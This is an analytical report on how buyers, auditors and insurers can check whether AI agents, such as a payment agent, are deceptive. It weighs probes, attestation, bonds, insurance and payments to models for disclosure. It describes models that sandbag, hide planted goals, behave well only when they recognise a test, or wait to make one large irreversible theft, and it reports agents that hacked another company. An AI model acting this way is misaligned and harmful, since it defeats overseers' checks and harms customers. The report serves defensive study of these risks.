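Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support a high-confidence claim about a model's beliefs, such as 95% confidence that it doesn't believe it has a particular goal. They still think detectors could plausibly help as one tool among several. The same seems true for payment agents, where a flag could be a good reason to check an invoice by hand but not to reject a vendor.

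### Audits of models with planted secrets

In a hidden-objective audit, one team trains a model to pursue a secret goal and another team tries to find it. FAR.AI summarises two such exercises. In one, run by Anthropic, the team that could see only the model's inputs and outputs failed to find the hidden misbehaviour. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the investigators could not identify which models were deliberately underperforming when they relied on the same limited access. Both results suggest that a model can keep a secret from people who only talk to it, even when they know it may have one.

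FAR.AI's summary doesn't report how often the investigators accused honest models. Without this rate, a buyer can't tell how much to trust an accusation. A team that accused every model would catch every one with a planted secret, but would also reject all 950 honest vendors.

Cooney and colleagues partly address this by adding control questions. Their set for models that secretly assume the user's gender has 78 questions about gender and 80 about topics the models were not trained to lie about, such as the user's age or hair colour. False alarms on the control questions lower a detector's balanced accuracy. But the honest answers to these questions still come from models trained to lie about something else. An auditor deciding whether to certify a payment agent needs to know how often the method wrongly flags a model with no secret, and answers from models that have one are an imperfect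 substitute.

### The signals compared

The table covers only evidence that comes from the model. Each signal is useful to the extent that it is harder for a deceptive system to fake than for an honest one to provide.

| Signal | Cost to an honest system | Cost to a deceptive system | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own statements | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | The model denies what it is hiding, or isn't aware of it |
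| Test scores | Fees, delay and false rejections | The same fees, plus more failures if it can't recognise the test | The model behaves well only during the test |
| Conduct in long use | Months of waiting, and checks on finished work | Giving up frequent misconduct | The misconduct is rare or leaves no trace |
| Written reasoning | Keeping the reasoning readable and not penalising what it contains | Planning without writing the plan down, which is harder on difficult tasks | Training teaches the model to leave things out, or less of the reasoning takes place in text |
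| Internal activations | Giving outsiders access, and investigating false alarms | Changing how it represents the truth, possibly at some loss of ability | The probe reacts to wording, misses unfamiliar kinds of lie, or loses its value because the developer trained against it |

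## What cryptographic and hardware attestation can prove

Test scores, written reasoning and probe readings are evidence about one particular model, so they are worth little if the vendor serves a different one. Attestation lets a customer check that the agent paying its invoices runs on the model that passed the test, without the vendor having to reveal the model.

### Hashes, secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

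A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing even one of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, produces a completely different hash. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash, so a developer that publishes the hash of its weights can't later pass off other weights as the same model. Cryptographers call this a commitment. A full commitment also mixes in a random number so that the published string reveals nothing about the file.

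A hash identifies a file but doesn't show that a computer used it. Secure hardware can show this. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator can't read or alter. When a program starts in an enclave, the chip hashes it. The program can add hashes of its inputs and outputs, and the chip signs a statement containing these hashes with a key that never leaves the hardware. Anyone can check the signature using the manufacturer's public key. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on an agent by tampering with the program, the signed statement or the agent's answer. The checks caught all 210 attempts.

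A zero-knowledge proof needs no special chip. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how it works for neural networks. The developer rewrites the model's computation as a long list of equations and commits to the intermediate values. The checker then asks random questions about them. Most of the computation consists of large sums, and a method called sumcheck can check a sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* rounds of questions, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. A developer that starts with a false total will almost certainly contradict itself. The checker learns that the committed weights produced this answer from this input, but nothing else about the weights.

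### One attested evaluation, step by step

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full procedure using secure hardware. For the payment agent, it would work as follows.

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on a test program and a set of test invoices.
2. An enclave starts from a published software image and creates new encryption keys. The chip signs a statement of which image is running and what its public key is, and the developer and the auditor both check it.
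3. The developer encrypts its weights so that only the enclave can read them. The auditor does the same with the test program and invoices, so neither sees the other's files.
4. The enclave hashes the model and the test, runs the test and produces a single score.
5. The chip signs a statement linking the hashes to the score, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
6. When a customer uses the agent, another enclave fetches the signed score and hashes the weights that the developer has loaded. It stops if the hashes differ. Each answer carries a signature linking the customer's request, the answer, the model and the score.

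The team's prototype ran on an Amazon enclave without a graphics processor (GPU), so the researchers had to compress their model, Llama 3.1 8B. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full model on an ordinary GPU. The procedure lets a developer have the compressed version tested and serve the full one, with a signed statement that the compressed version was made from the full one. This weakens the guarantee, because two models that answer differently may not be equally honest. Newer secure hardware includes GPUs, which makes compression less necessary.

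*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with zero-knowledge proofs. The developer commits to its weights, the auditor then chooses the test texts, and the developer proves the score those weights achieve on them.

The order of these steps matters because a developer that knows the test first can design its training data around it, as Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*. One model trained this way had a certified accuracy of over 99% on the test but scored below 30% on new examples of the same kind. Six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable. The auditor therefore needs fresh test data that is independent of the model. Under Liang and colleagues' procedure, the developer sees the questions once it has committed, so the auditor can't safely reuse them for the next version,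 whereas an enclave can keep them secret.

### What a valid certificate leaves open

Suppose the payment agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test and misdirects money otherwise. Its weights are the same in both situations, so the hashes match and every signature is valid. Attestation proves which model was tested and that the same model is now running. This prevents the developer from substituting another model, but the model itself can still be deceptive.

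In the earlier example of 1,000 vendors, suppose the 50 with deceptive agents know that their agents are deceptive. Without attestation, each can submit an honest agent for the test and serve the deceptive one afterwards.

| Deceptive agents among those that pass | If they can't recognise the test | If they recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors can swap agents after the test | 45 of 900 (5.0%) | 45 of 900 (5.0%) |
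| Attestation prevents the swap | 10 of 865 (1.2%) | 45 of 900 (5.0%) |

Attestation lowers the risk of deception only if the test works. A vendor that doesn't know its agent is deceptive has no reason to hide the deception by testing one model and deploying another, although attestation would still stop it from switching to a cheaper, untested model.

Jin and colleagues give a similar warning about guardrails, which are programs that check what an agent receives and sends. Their system proves that a guardrail ran, and they say nobody should advertise this as proof of safety. One guardrail they used caught only 54% of unsafe content. Customers also need to see a guardrail's code to know what the signature covers, so a malicious developer can study the same code to find ways around it.

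Attestation can still limit what a deceptive model can lie about. In Jin and colleagues' design, an attested program sits between the agent and the outside world. If a program like this handled every payment and kept the log, the agent could not leave a payment out. It could still approve a padded invoice, but the log would show the amount and the recipient. The agent must also be unable to interfere with the program, which it might manage to do if it can run its own commands inside the enclave.

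### Proving how a model was trained

A customer who wants to rely on an agent's written reasoning needs to know whether training penalised the content of that reasoning, as happened by accident in Google's run. A signed training record could replace the developer's word on this if it covered the grader and what the grader could see.

*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an enclave that signs hashes of the training data, the settings and the finished model. Large datasets stay on ordinary disks, where someone could alter them during training, so the enclave hashes each record and its position as it reads the record. It combines the hashes so that the reading order doesn't affect the result. In a test with GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, this added at most 5.6% to the training time.

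*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a cheaper but weaker form of proof, a ledger of hashes that links training documents to a model. An auditor can use it to check that nobody has altered the records, but not that the developer ran the training as described.

Zero-knowledge proofs can establish that each training step was correct, but they take much more computing time. Xia and colleagues tested a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model. For a model with 7 billion parameters, proving one step took 253 seconds, about 11,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving 1,000 steps would take about 70 hours. Liang and colleagues avoid this computation by proving only the finished model's score, so their proof doesn't establish which data the developer used.

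Developers may also want to prove that they did not train on particular data, and *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a way to show this. An honest developer could use it to answer the charge that it had trained its model on the auditor's questions. But even a complete training record wouldn't show what the model had learned. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to please its grader without anyone intending it, and the record would correctly show an ordinary training run.

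### Tying a running agent to a tested version

An agent consists of a model, its instructions, its tools and the software that connects them. Removing the payment agent's instruction to match each invoice to an order could do as much damage as changing the model's weights. The agent's identity should therefore cover all these parts, for example as a signed list of their hashes with the test results and an expiry date. In *NanoZK* (2026), a system for proving a model's answers, the checker compares the commitment to the weights with the model's announced identity. This check covers the model but not the agent's instructions, tools or connecting software.

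Often no single company can attest to the whole agent. Jin and colleagues' agent, for example, sent its requests to GPT-5.1 over the internet, so the enclave could prove which code sent them but not which weights produced the replies. A vendor that builds on another company's model can attest only to its own part, and the model's developer would have to attest to the rest.

Updates are another difficulty. Mittal would invalidate the earlier evidence whenever the model version changes, and gives an example of a claim that is valid for thirty days. This is sensible but can be expensive. If an audit costs $10 per contract and the vendor has to repeat it after each of two updates, the total cost is $30, more than the $20 of value that an honest contract creates. The vendor could delay updates, but its customers would then wait longer for improvements and security fixes.

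### What attestation costs

The best current figures for secure GPUs come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Asad and Grunseid, who work for a company in the confidential computing business, ran the same work on the same machine with the protection on and off. The table sets their results beside measurements of other methods.

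| Task | Extra time or money | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model on secure GPUs, well-configured software | 1–3% lower throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| The same, with standard software | 30–40% lower throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training on eight secure GPUs | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Hashing and signing a knowledge test, on a machine that is already secure | 0.9–11.2% more time | Chantasantitam and colleagues |
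| Running an agent and guardrail in an enclave | 25–38% more time, and $0.192 an hour for the server instead of $0.0104 | Jin and colleagues |
| Zero-knowledge proof of one pass over 512 tokens, 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations | Liang and colleagues |
| Zero-knowledge proof of one pass over 2,048 tokens, 7 billion parameters | About 25 minutes | Xia and colleagues |

Secure GPUs compute as fast as ordinary ones but lose time, mainly encrypting the commands and data that move between chips. Better software avoids much of this delay. An older generation lost 4–8% of its throughput, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025).

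Some overhead is fixed, so it matters less the more a system is used. Hashing a model with 8 billion parameters took Chantasantitam and colleagues about 27 seconds. Hashing and signing roughly tripled the time of one short run, from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, but lengthened a 50-question session only from 227 to 256 seconds. The server in Jin and colleagues' experiment costs about 18 times as much as an ordinary one, but the difference is only about $133 a month. If it could serve 100 customers, the difference would be $1.33 a month for each.

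Zero-knowledge proofs still take far more computing time. At 131 seconds per proof, one GPU would need about 36 hours to prove the results of 1,000 test invoices of 512 tokens each, and longer for an agent that writes long replies. But proving times are falling quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. In August 2026 the start-up Attestable reported 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one GPU, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. The company had not published the total proving time or named its proof system, so outsiders could not assess the system's security.

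Less demanding checks are already fast. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes about 6 milliseconds to commit to a model's internal values, compared with 388 seconds for a full zero-knowledge proof. But its users have to accept assumptions about how neural networks behave, as well as the usual cryptographic ones.

A signed score can serve every customer, so they don't need to repeat one another's tests. The developer doesn't have to show anyone its weights and the auditor can keep its questions secret, so neither has to make a disclosure that might have prevented the test. The main expense is secure hardware or proof generation, which the developer or deployer pays for first. Checking costs the customer almost nothing. It took about 5 milliseconds in Jin and colleagues' system, and usually takes at most a few seconds for a zero-knowledge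 proof of a model's answer.

### Does attestation only move the trust?

A buyer who distrusts the vendor may have no better reason to trust the auditor that runs the test or the company that makes the chip. The vendor might bribe the auditor, and the chip might have a flaw. A chip flaw is a serious worry when the vendor runs its agent in its own data centre, because the vendor then has physical control of the hardware. noze reports that Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the H100's protection. Renting the machine from a cloud company makes such an attack harder for the vendor, but the buyer then has to trust the cloud company.

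Mittal suggests several safeguards against unreliable auditors. Auditors can publish their results in a log and use tests that anyone can re-run, which would expose invented scores. They can also post a bond, which they lose to the customer if a repeat test shows they inflated a score. Customers can consult several auditors and give less weight to any whose predictions turn out too optimistic. A customer that trusts none of them can still run its own tests, at greater expense.

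These replies work better for skill than for honesty. If a deceptive agent leaves no trace, customers won't notice that the auditor's prediction was wrong. If anyone can repeat a public test, the developer can also prepare for it, and Luck and colleagues exploited this weakness. An auditor could prevent this by publishing the hash of a secret test beforehand and the test itself afterwards. Others could then repeat the test, but the auditor would need new questions for the next model. Mittal also accepts that a log won't reveal whether an auditor chose its tests to favour a client.

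To reduce dependence on one chip maker, Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several makers' hardware, so that each customer can choose which signature to trust. This gives the developer more credibility but also increases the risk of theft, because every enclave receives a copy of the weights and a flaw in any of them could leak the model.

Another option is to check the hardware's output. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) uses secure hardware for ordinary answers and adds zero-knowledge proofs at random, at a simulated extra cost of $0.07 per query. For a payment contract with 100 queries, that would be $7 of the $20 available. In *VeriLLM* (2025), the provider commits to its intermediate results and outsiders re-run randomly chosen parts. A single honest checker is enough to prove that the provider cheated. The checkers need the model's weights, so this approach suits open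 models better than secret ones.

Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust a chip maker, but someone still has to check the software. Xia and colleagues found that one public proving program accepted altered weights because its code did not tie the weights' values to the claim it was proving. The underlying mathematics was not at fault, but a customer relying on the program would have had no protection against a swapped model.

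The essay *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* proposes open code and several independent checks as the answer to who verifies the verifier. It also argues that refusing a check amounts to a confession when the check can be shown to expose no legitimate secret. That is too harsh while proofs are expensive, because an honest start-up may be unable to afford one. Accepting the check is also weak evidence that a model is not deceptive, because a developer that doesn't know its model is deceptive has no reason to refuse and will still get a valid certificate.

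## Guarantees, insurance, reputation and payments for disclosure

A deceptive model can have a valid certificate, so a buyer may prefer to make the vendor pay for failures instead of asking it for proof. An honest vendor can agree to this at little cost because it expects few failures, while a deceptive vendor expects to pay more often, as long as someone catches its agent.

### Bonds and warranties

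A vendor that posts a bond hands money to a third party and loses it if its agent turns out to have deceived the customer. A warranty is a promise to pay in the same event, without setting the money aside. Let *B* be the amount at stake, *q* the probability that someone detects and proves the deception, and *g* the vendor's gain from deceiving. A vendor that deceives gains *g* but expects to lose *qB*, so honesty pays better if

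*qB* > *g*.

In the worked example, *g* is the $20 that a vendor saves by skipping the extra training and monitoring. The table shows the size of the bond that cancels out this gain, and what it would cost an honest vendor to tie up that much money for a year at 5% interest.

| Chance of detection and proof | Bond needed | Yearly cost to an honest vendor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $40 | $2 |
| 10% | $200 | $10 |
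| 5% | $400 | $20 |
| 1% | $2,000 | $100 |

An honest contract creates only $20 of value, so no bond is worth posting if the chance of detection is 5% or lower. Wrongful claims raise this 5% threshold. If 1% of honest vendors lose their bonds by mistake, the bond needed at a 10% chance of detection grows to about $222, and an honest vendor's cost rises from $10 to about $13.

Proving a breach can be harder than noticing a loss. *An AI Agent Can Pass Every Check And Still Make A Payment* (Hinton, 2026) gives an example from Shufti, a company that verifies agents' identities. An agent with permission to make payments of up to $5,000 sends $4,000 that the account's owner never meant to send. The payment is within the agent's permissions, so a bond that covers only unauthorised transfers would pay nothing.

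A bond also fails to deter very large harm if the vendor doesn't have enough money to post it. Suppose a dishonest vendor could use its agent to divert $100,000 beyond recovery, with a 50% chance of being caught. The bond would have to exceed $200,000 to deter the theft. A start-up with $50,000 in assets can't post that much. It can expect to lose at most $25,000, so the theft is still worth $75,000 to it on average. Levine (2025), in *AI Insurance Is Expensive*, gives the extreme case in which AI wipes out humanity and nobody is left to sue.

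These calculations assume that the vendor knows whether its system is deceptive. In the earlier example of a vendor that doesn't know, spending $15 on care lowered the chance of deception from 6% to 2%. Because that care prevents deception in only 4% of cases, it is worth buying only if 0.04*qB* is more than $15. Even with a 50% chance of detection, the bond would have to exceed $750, and tying up that much money would cost $37.50 a year. Bonds therefore work much better against a vendor that lies than against one that hasn't checked carefully enough.

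The model loses nothing when its vendor forfeits a bond. The bond would improve the model's behavior only if it led the vendor to train or monitor the model differently, or if the model's goals happened to include protecting the vendor's money.

### The premium that a good name has to earn

Customers can also punish a vendor by leaving. Klein and Leffler argued in 1981 that this keeps quality high only if the seller earns a premium on each sale, because a seller that breaks even loses nothing when customers leave. The future premiums must be worth more than the gain from cheating.

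Let *m* be the vendor's profit on an honest contract, with δ again the weight it gives to next year's income. Staying honest for ever is worth *m*/(1 − δ). Cheating every year until a customer finds out is worth (*m* + *g*)/(1 − δ(1 − *q*)). Honesty pays at least as well if

*m* ≥ *g*(1 − δ)/(δ*q*).

With *g* = $20 and δ = 0.9, the premium must be at least $2.22 if customers always discover cheating, and $4.44 if they discover it half the time. If they discover it less than about 11% of the time, the premium would have to exceed the $20 that an honest contract creates. The buyer pays this premium as part of the price, even if nobody does an audit.

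Shapiro added in 1983 that a seller must first build its reputation by supplying good quality at the price of an unproven product, and that the premium it earns later repays the loss. In the worked example, buyers pay at most $75 for an unproven payment agent, so an honest newcomer with costs of $80 would lose at least $5 on every contract until buyers trusted it.

*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) applies this reasoning to companies that buy answers from AI models and resell them. A reseller can pay to check the answers, but customers can't see whether it does. A customer who gets a false answer leaves for good. If resellers place no value on future business, none of them checks anything. Otherwise, they check more when more of their customers have a lot to lose, as in law and medicine.

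In their numerical example, the basic model gives false answers 20% of the time and costs the reseller 0.05 per answer, where 1 is the value of a correct answer to an ordinary customer. By their formulas, enough checking to halve the error rate costs another 0.125 per answer. But a reseller that charged only its total cost of 0.175 would make no profit and so have no reason to keep checking. The price has to be about 0.36, which means that the customer pays more to give the reseller a reason to check than for the checking.

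Resellers can also buy a better model, which is wrong 13% of the time and costs 0.30. They do so once high-stakes customers make up about a quarter of the market. Below that share, resellers do better by buying the cheap model and checking its answers more carefully.

This model assumes that customers always notice a false answer. If they noticed only one in ten, the price needed to sustain the same amount of checking would rise to about 0.95, more than the 0.75 that the answer would be worth to an ordinary customer. Reputation is therefore a poor remedy for errors that an agent conceals, though it works well for those that come to light.

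### How a deceptive system can outlast its record

A good record can also increase the temptation to cheat, because customers trust the agent with more money. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can steal some of the money it handles and start again under a new identity. Suppose it can take 30% of the money, earns a 2% fee if it stays honest, and needs $300 to start again. While it handles $1,000 at a time, theft brings in $300 and costs $300, so the $20 fee is better. Once it handles $10,000, theft nets $2,700, compared with a $200 fee.

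The agent may still lose more in future fees than it gains from the theft. If not, the market can require a stake that grows with the money handled. In this example, a stake of 25%, or $2,500, would cancel out the immediate gain. Gatta and colleagues treat the loss of the stake as certain. If customers discovered only one theft in ten, the stake would have to be at least $25,000, and honest agents would have to tie up that money too.

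A patient deceptive system can exploit this by behaving well until it controls enough to make one act worthwhile. If the act is irreversible, the system may not care about losing future customers. Reputation constrains a vendor because the vendor wants future income, but a model with some other aim may be willing to sacrifice its vendor's entire business.

Updates make a vendor's good record weaker evidence, just as they do old test results. A vendor that has spent five years building a good reputation has a strong reason to test the next version carefully, but those five years are only indirect evidence about how that version behaves. If customers ignored the earlier record after every update, an honest vendor might never finish paying to build its reputation.

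### Insurance

A start-up's guarantee is worth little if the start-up can't pay. An insurer can back the guarantee, and has its own reasons to check what it is insuring. This rewards honesty only if insurers are willing to cover AI and can charge safer vendors less.

Many insurers have been moving away from covering losses from AI. Ordinary business policies used to cover these losses because they didn't mention AI, which lawyers call "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms behind most American general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to injury and damage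 under product liability cover.

*Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen insurers increasingly ask state regulators for permission to use these forms. The forms matter less for a payment agent than for an AI system that designs machine parts, because a misdirected payment usually causes none of the injuries they list. But an exclusion like this applies to every generative AI system, so a vendor can't escape it by proving that its system is honest.

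Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence for pricing AI risk, told an interviewer that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it, and that many companies have lost cover without knowing it (Hinton 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh has warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Both have something to sell to worried customers, but the new exclusion forms certainly exist.

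Some insurers sell cover made for AI. Munich Re has offered aiSure since 2018 but had few buyers at first (Banham, 2022, *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market*). The policy backs a vendor's promise about its AI's performance. A version sold with the insurer Mosaic covers up to 15 million euros or dollars (Coverager, *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*) and pays when a system misses an accuracy target agreed in advance (The Royal Gazette, *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*).

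An accuracy target is easy to enforce because both sides can measure it. For the same reason, it offers little protection against an agent that performs well on whatever the policy measures. Munich Re describes its cover as suited to frequent, small losses, but a patient deceptive agent would cause a rare, large loss.

Newer products cover AI agents more directly. In November 2026, Cowbell launched a separate policy covering small and mid-size firms' liability for AI agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). The start-up Harbor wants to monitor all of a company's agents, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (Insurance Business, 2026). An insurer that monitors agents in use gets evidence that no pre-sale test can provide, but the customer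 has to give the insurer extensive access.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025, combines insurance with certification. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, reports that the company's standard for agents, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls and that AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter. Zeltser also notes that the vendor decides which agent to certify, and that documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and harm to society. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests and issues the certificates. Its founders say that also selling the insurance keeps the company careful, because it would lose money on a bad agent it had certified.

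### Do safer systems pay lower premiums?

AIUC promised at its launch to base its prices on how safe a system is. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, compared this to car insurers' discounts for airbags (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). The founders explained their pricing method on a podcast whose host had invested in the company (The Cognitive Revolution, *Underwriting Superintelligence*). Insurers normally set prices from past losses, but AI changes too quickly for that. AIUC therefore runs test attacks on an agent and counts the failures, and the insurer then estimates what each failure would cost in real use.

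Kvist said that some kinds of attack succeed up to 25% of the time in the first round, and that the rate often falls by 90% once the vendor has made repairs. That would justify a large discount. But the founders were describing how insurers could set premiums, and did not compare premiums that customers had paid. Kvist also said that insurers did not know how to price AI risk in their existing policies, and a year later Lyons still describes insurers as having little loss history to work from. For now, insurers seem to distinguish between systems more by what they refuse to cover than by what they charge.

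In the worked example, the insurance premium depends on whether deceptive agents can recognise the test. Suppose an insurer covers the $400 loss from a deceptive payment agent. If it can't tell vendors apart, it has to charge 5% of $400, or $20, which is all the value that an honest contract creates. If it insures only agents that pass a test deceptive ones can't recognise, the premium falls to about $4.60. If they can recognise it, the premium goes back to $20.

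An insurer also pays only for losses that customers discover. If they discovered one deception in ten, claims would average $2 per contract instead of $20, and the insurer would have little reason to look for the other nine. A low premium may therefore mean either that an agent is honest or that it hides its deception well.

Insurance is harder still when vendors share a model, because their agents could all be deceptive at once. An insurer of 1,000 independent agents would rarely face claims of more than $30,000. If the agents shared a model, the insurer would have a 5% chance of owing $400,000. Chubb warns in its guide for risk managers that losses from AI may become more correlated. Kvist expects insurers to cap what they cover, as they do for American nuclear power stations, where the government takes on losses above a limit.

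Insurance can weaken a guarantee. The Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) describes an arrangement in which the vendor promises to pay the customer for poor performance and an insurer covers that payment. The vendor then has less to lose from a bad agent, unless it must pay part of each claim or its premium rises when it takes less care. The model pays no premium, so insurance can influence it only through what the vendor does.

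### Paying a model to reveal itself

A developer could also pay the model itself for information about whether its goals conflict with ours, as Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* suggests. The payment might be computing time for the model to use as it likes or money for causes it chooses, with enough oversight to prevent it from using either to gain control.

This is screening by a menu of contracts. The model can carry on as before, or it can reveal hidden aims and collect a payment *W*. Suppose a misaligned model expects to gain *V* by staying hidden, and believes with probability *t* that the developer will keep its promise. It does better by revealing itself if

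*tW* > *V*.

If *W* is 100 and *V* is 20, the model has to assign at least a 20% chance to the promise being genuine. If it assigns 10%, the developer would have to offer more than 200. If the payment requires evidence and not just a confession, an honest model behaves as before, because it has no hidden aims to reveal. Redwood Research points out that even a confession without evidence would be informative, because a model that is honest, aligned and aware of its own goals would not make one.

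The offer could be useful even if most deceptive models refused it. If 15 of the 50 deceptive agents in the worked example accepted, 35 would remain among 985, or 3.6%. That is below the 4% maximum at which honest vendors can stay in business, and no honest agent would have failed a test. If only five accepted, the share would be 4.5%, still too high.

But models have good reasons not to believe the offer. Researchers routinely put them in invented situations, and developers control most of what they see. No law protects an AI system from fraud, as Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) notes. Redwood Research criticises an experiment in the *Sleeper agents* paper in which the researchers did not follow through even when the model confessed. In another experiment, Ryan Greenblatt offered Claude a deal to reveal its misalignment and kept the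 main promises. The original prompt still contained false statements about how Anthropic trained its models, although Anthropic's model welfare lead explained the real situation when Claude asked.

Redwood Research proposes that developers make such offers believable by never faking them in experiments. It also suggests that developers use a special string of text only alongside true statements, and compensate models that suffer by helping humans. Forethought's May 2026 draft turns these ideas into a company policy. The company would filter the special text out of users' messages, log every authorised use and publish a quarterly report. It would also keep the weights of every model it deploys, so that it could later give the models what it owes them.

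The draft allows two exceptions. The data for a model's initial training may include false statements beside the special text, and the company may use the text falsely when testing certain models if it has taught them to expect this. The draft states an intention to compensate models but makes no firm commitment. Forethought describes its work as a rough research note based on a few days' thought, and is not sure that such a policy is the best approach. A suspicious model could also mistake the policy itself for part of a test, although Forethought thinks an advanced model could plausibly recognise that years of public discussion were genuine.

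The offer would probably fail with the most dangerous models. No company could pay enough to match an 80% chance of taking over the world, and Redwood Research doubts that deals would help much with a model that had such a chance. Compensation in the distant future would not motivate a model whose goals extend only a year ahead. It is also unclear whether one running copy of a model would keep a deal that another copy made.

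A payment for disclosure goes to the model, unlike a bond or a premium, and can influence the model only if it wants something that humans can provide. Forethought is unsure whether ideas such as wanting apply to these systems. The developer also has a commercial reason not to offer the payment, because a model that accepted it might already be on sale.

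## Outside audits: their price, their access and who pays the auditor

A warranty or an insurance policy settles who loses money when an agent turns out to be deceptive, but someone still has to discover the deception. Customers can't read a developer's training records, and most can't look inside its model, but an outside auditor can do both if the developer agrees. The value of the verdict depends on how much the auditor saw and whether it could report bad findings without losing income it needs.

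### What an audit examines

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for auditing the developers of the most capable AI systems. The auditor would check a developer's safety and security claims, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. A deceptive payment agent would come under unintended behaviour, which includes a system pursuing the wrong goal.

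An audit like this looks at the company as well as the model. For the payment agent, the auditor might read the training records to learn whether a grader had penalised the model's written reasoning, as one did by accident at Google. The auditor might also ask whether staff left out a bad test result, and who can overrule a decision to delay a release. A customer can't learn any of this from a month of test invoices, or from an audited test run in secure hardware, which confirms only which model got which score.

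Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company chooses to supply and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. They describe level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. Level 2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, requires the auditor to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

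At level 4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company it is auditing, such as a vendor leaving bad results out of its brochure. But a truthful company can still have a deceptive model if nobody there has detected the deception. The auditor would then have to find something the developer had missed, using much the same tests, probes and written reasoning. Full access helps, though it doesn't improve the methods themselves. The teams that looked for planted secrets did badly when they could see only a model's inputs and outputs.

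An audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want every finding to state the conditions on which it depends and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. They would combine occasional deep examinations with automatic monitoring and a fresh review after each major release or serious incident. This is a sensible way to handle updates, but it makes auditing a permanent expense.

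Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that audit or insure AI, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, and would benefit if more developers had to buy audits. Still, they are well placed to know how audits work now, and their account is unflattering.

### What an audit costs

The clearest price for an outside audit comes from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 in free API credits, which pay for running OpenAI's models.

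Three people worked on site for six days, or at most 18 person-days, so the $400,000 in credits came to over $22,000 per person-day. The investigators needed the credits because they had more than a thousand very long transcripts to review and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI's own cost was probably lower than $400,000, because it sells credits for more than the computing costs. But that figure leaves out the salaries of METR's staff, which METR's donors paid.

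The investigators had planned a two-day visit. They returned once to clarify how OpenAI had built its datasets and to run more experiments. They returned again because their draft had noted gaps in the transcripts and OpenAI offered a fuller set. Under a fixed-price contract for two days' work, they would have had to report on incomplete records. A buyer comparing quotes from auditors should therefore ask what happens if the first batch of evidence isn't good enough.

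Other audits have needed more labour. From August to October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's time. Anthropic again paid no fee and supplied free tokens, the units developers use to meter model use.

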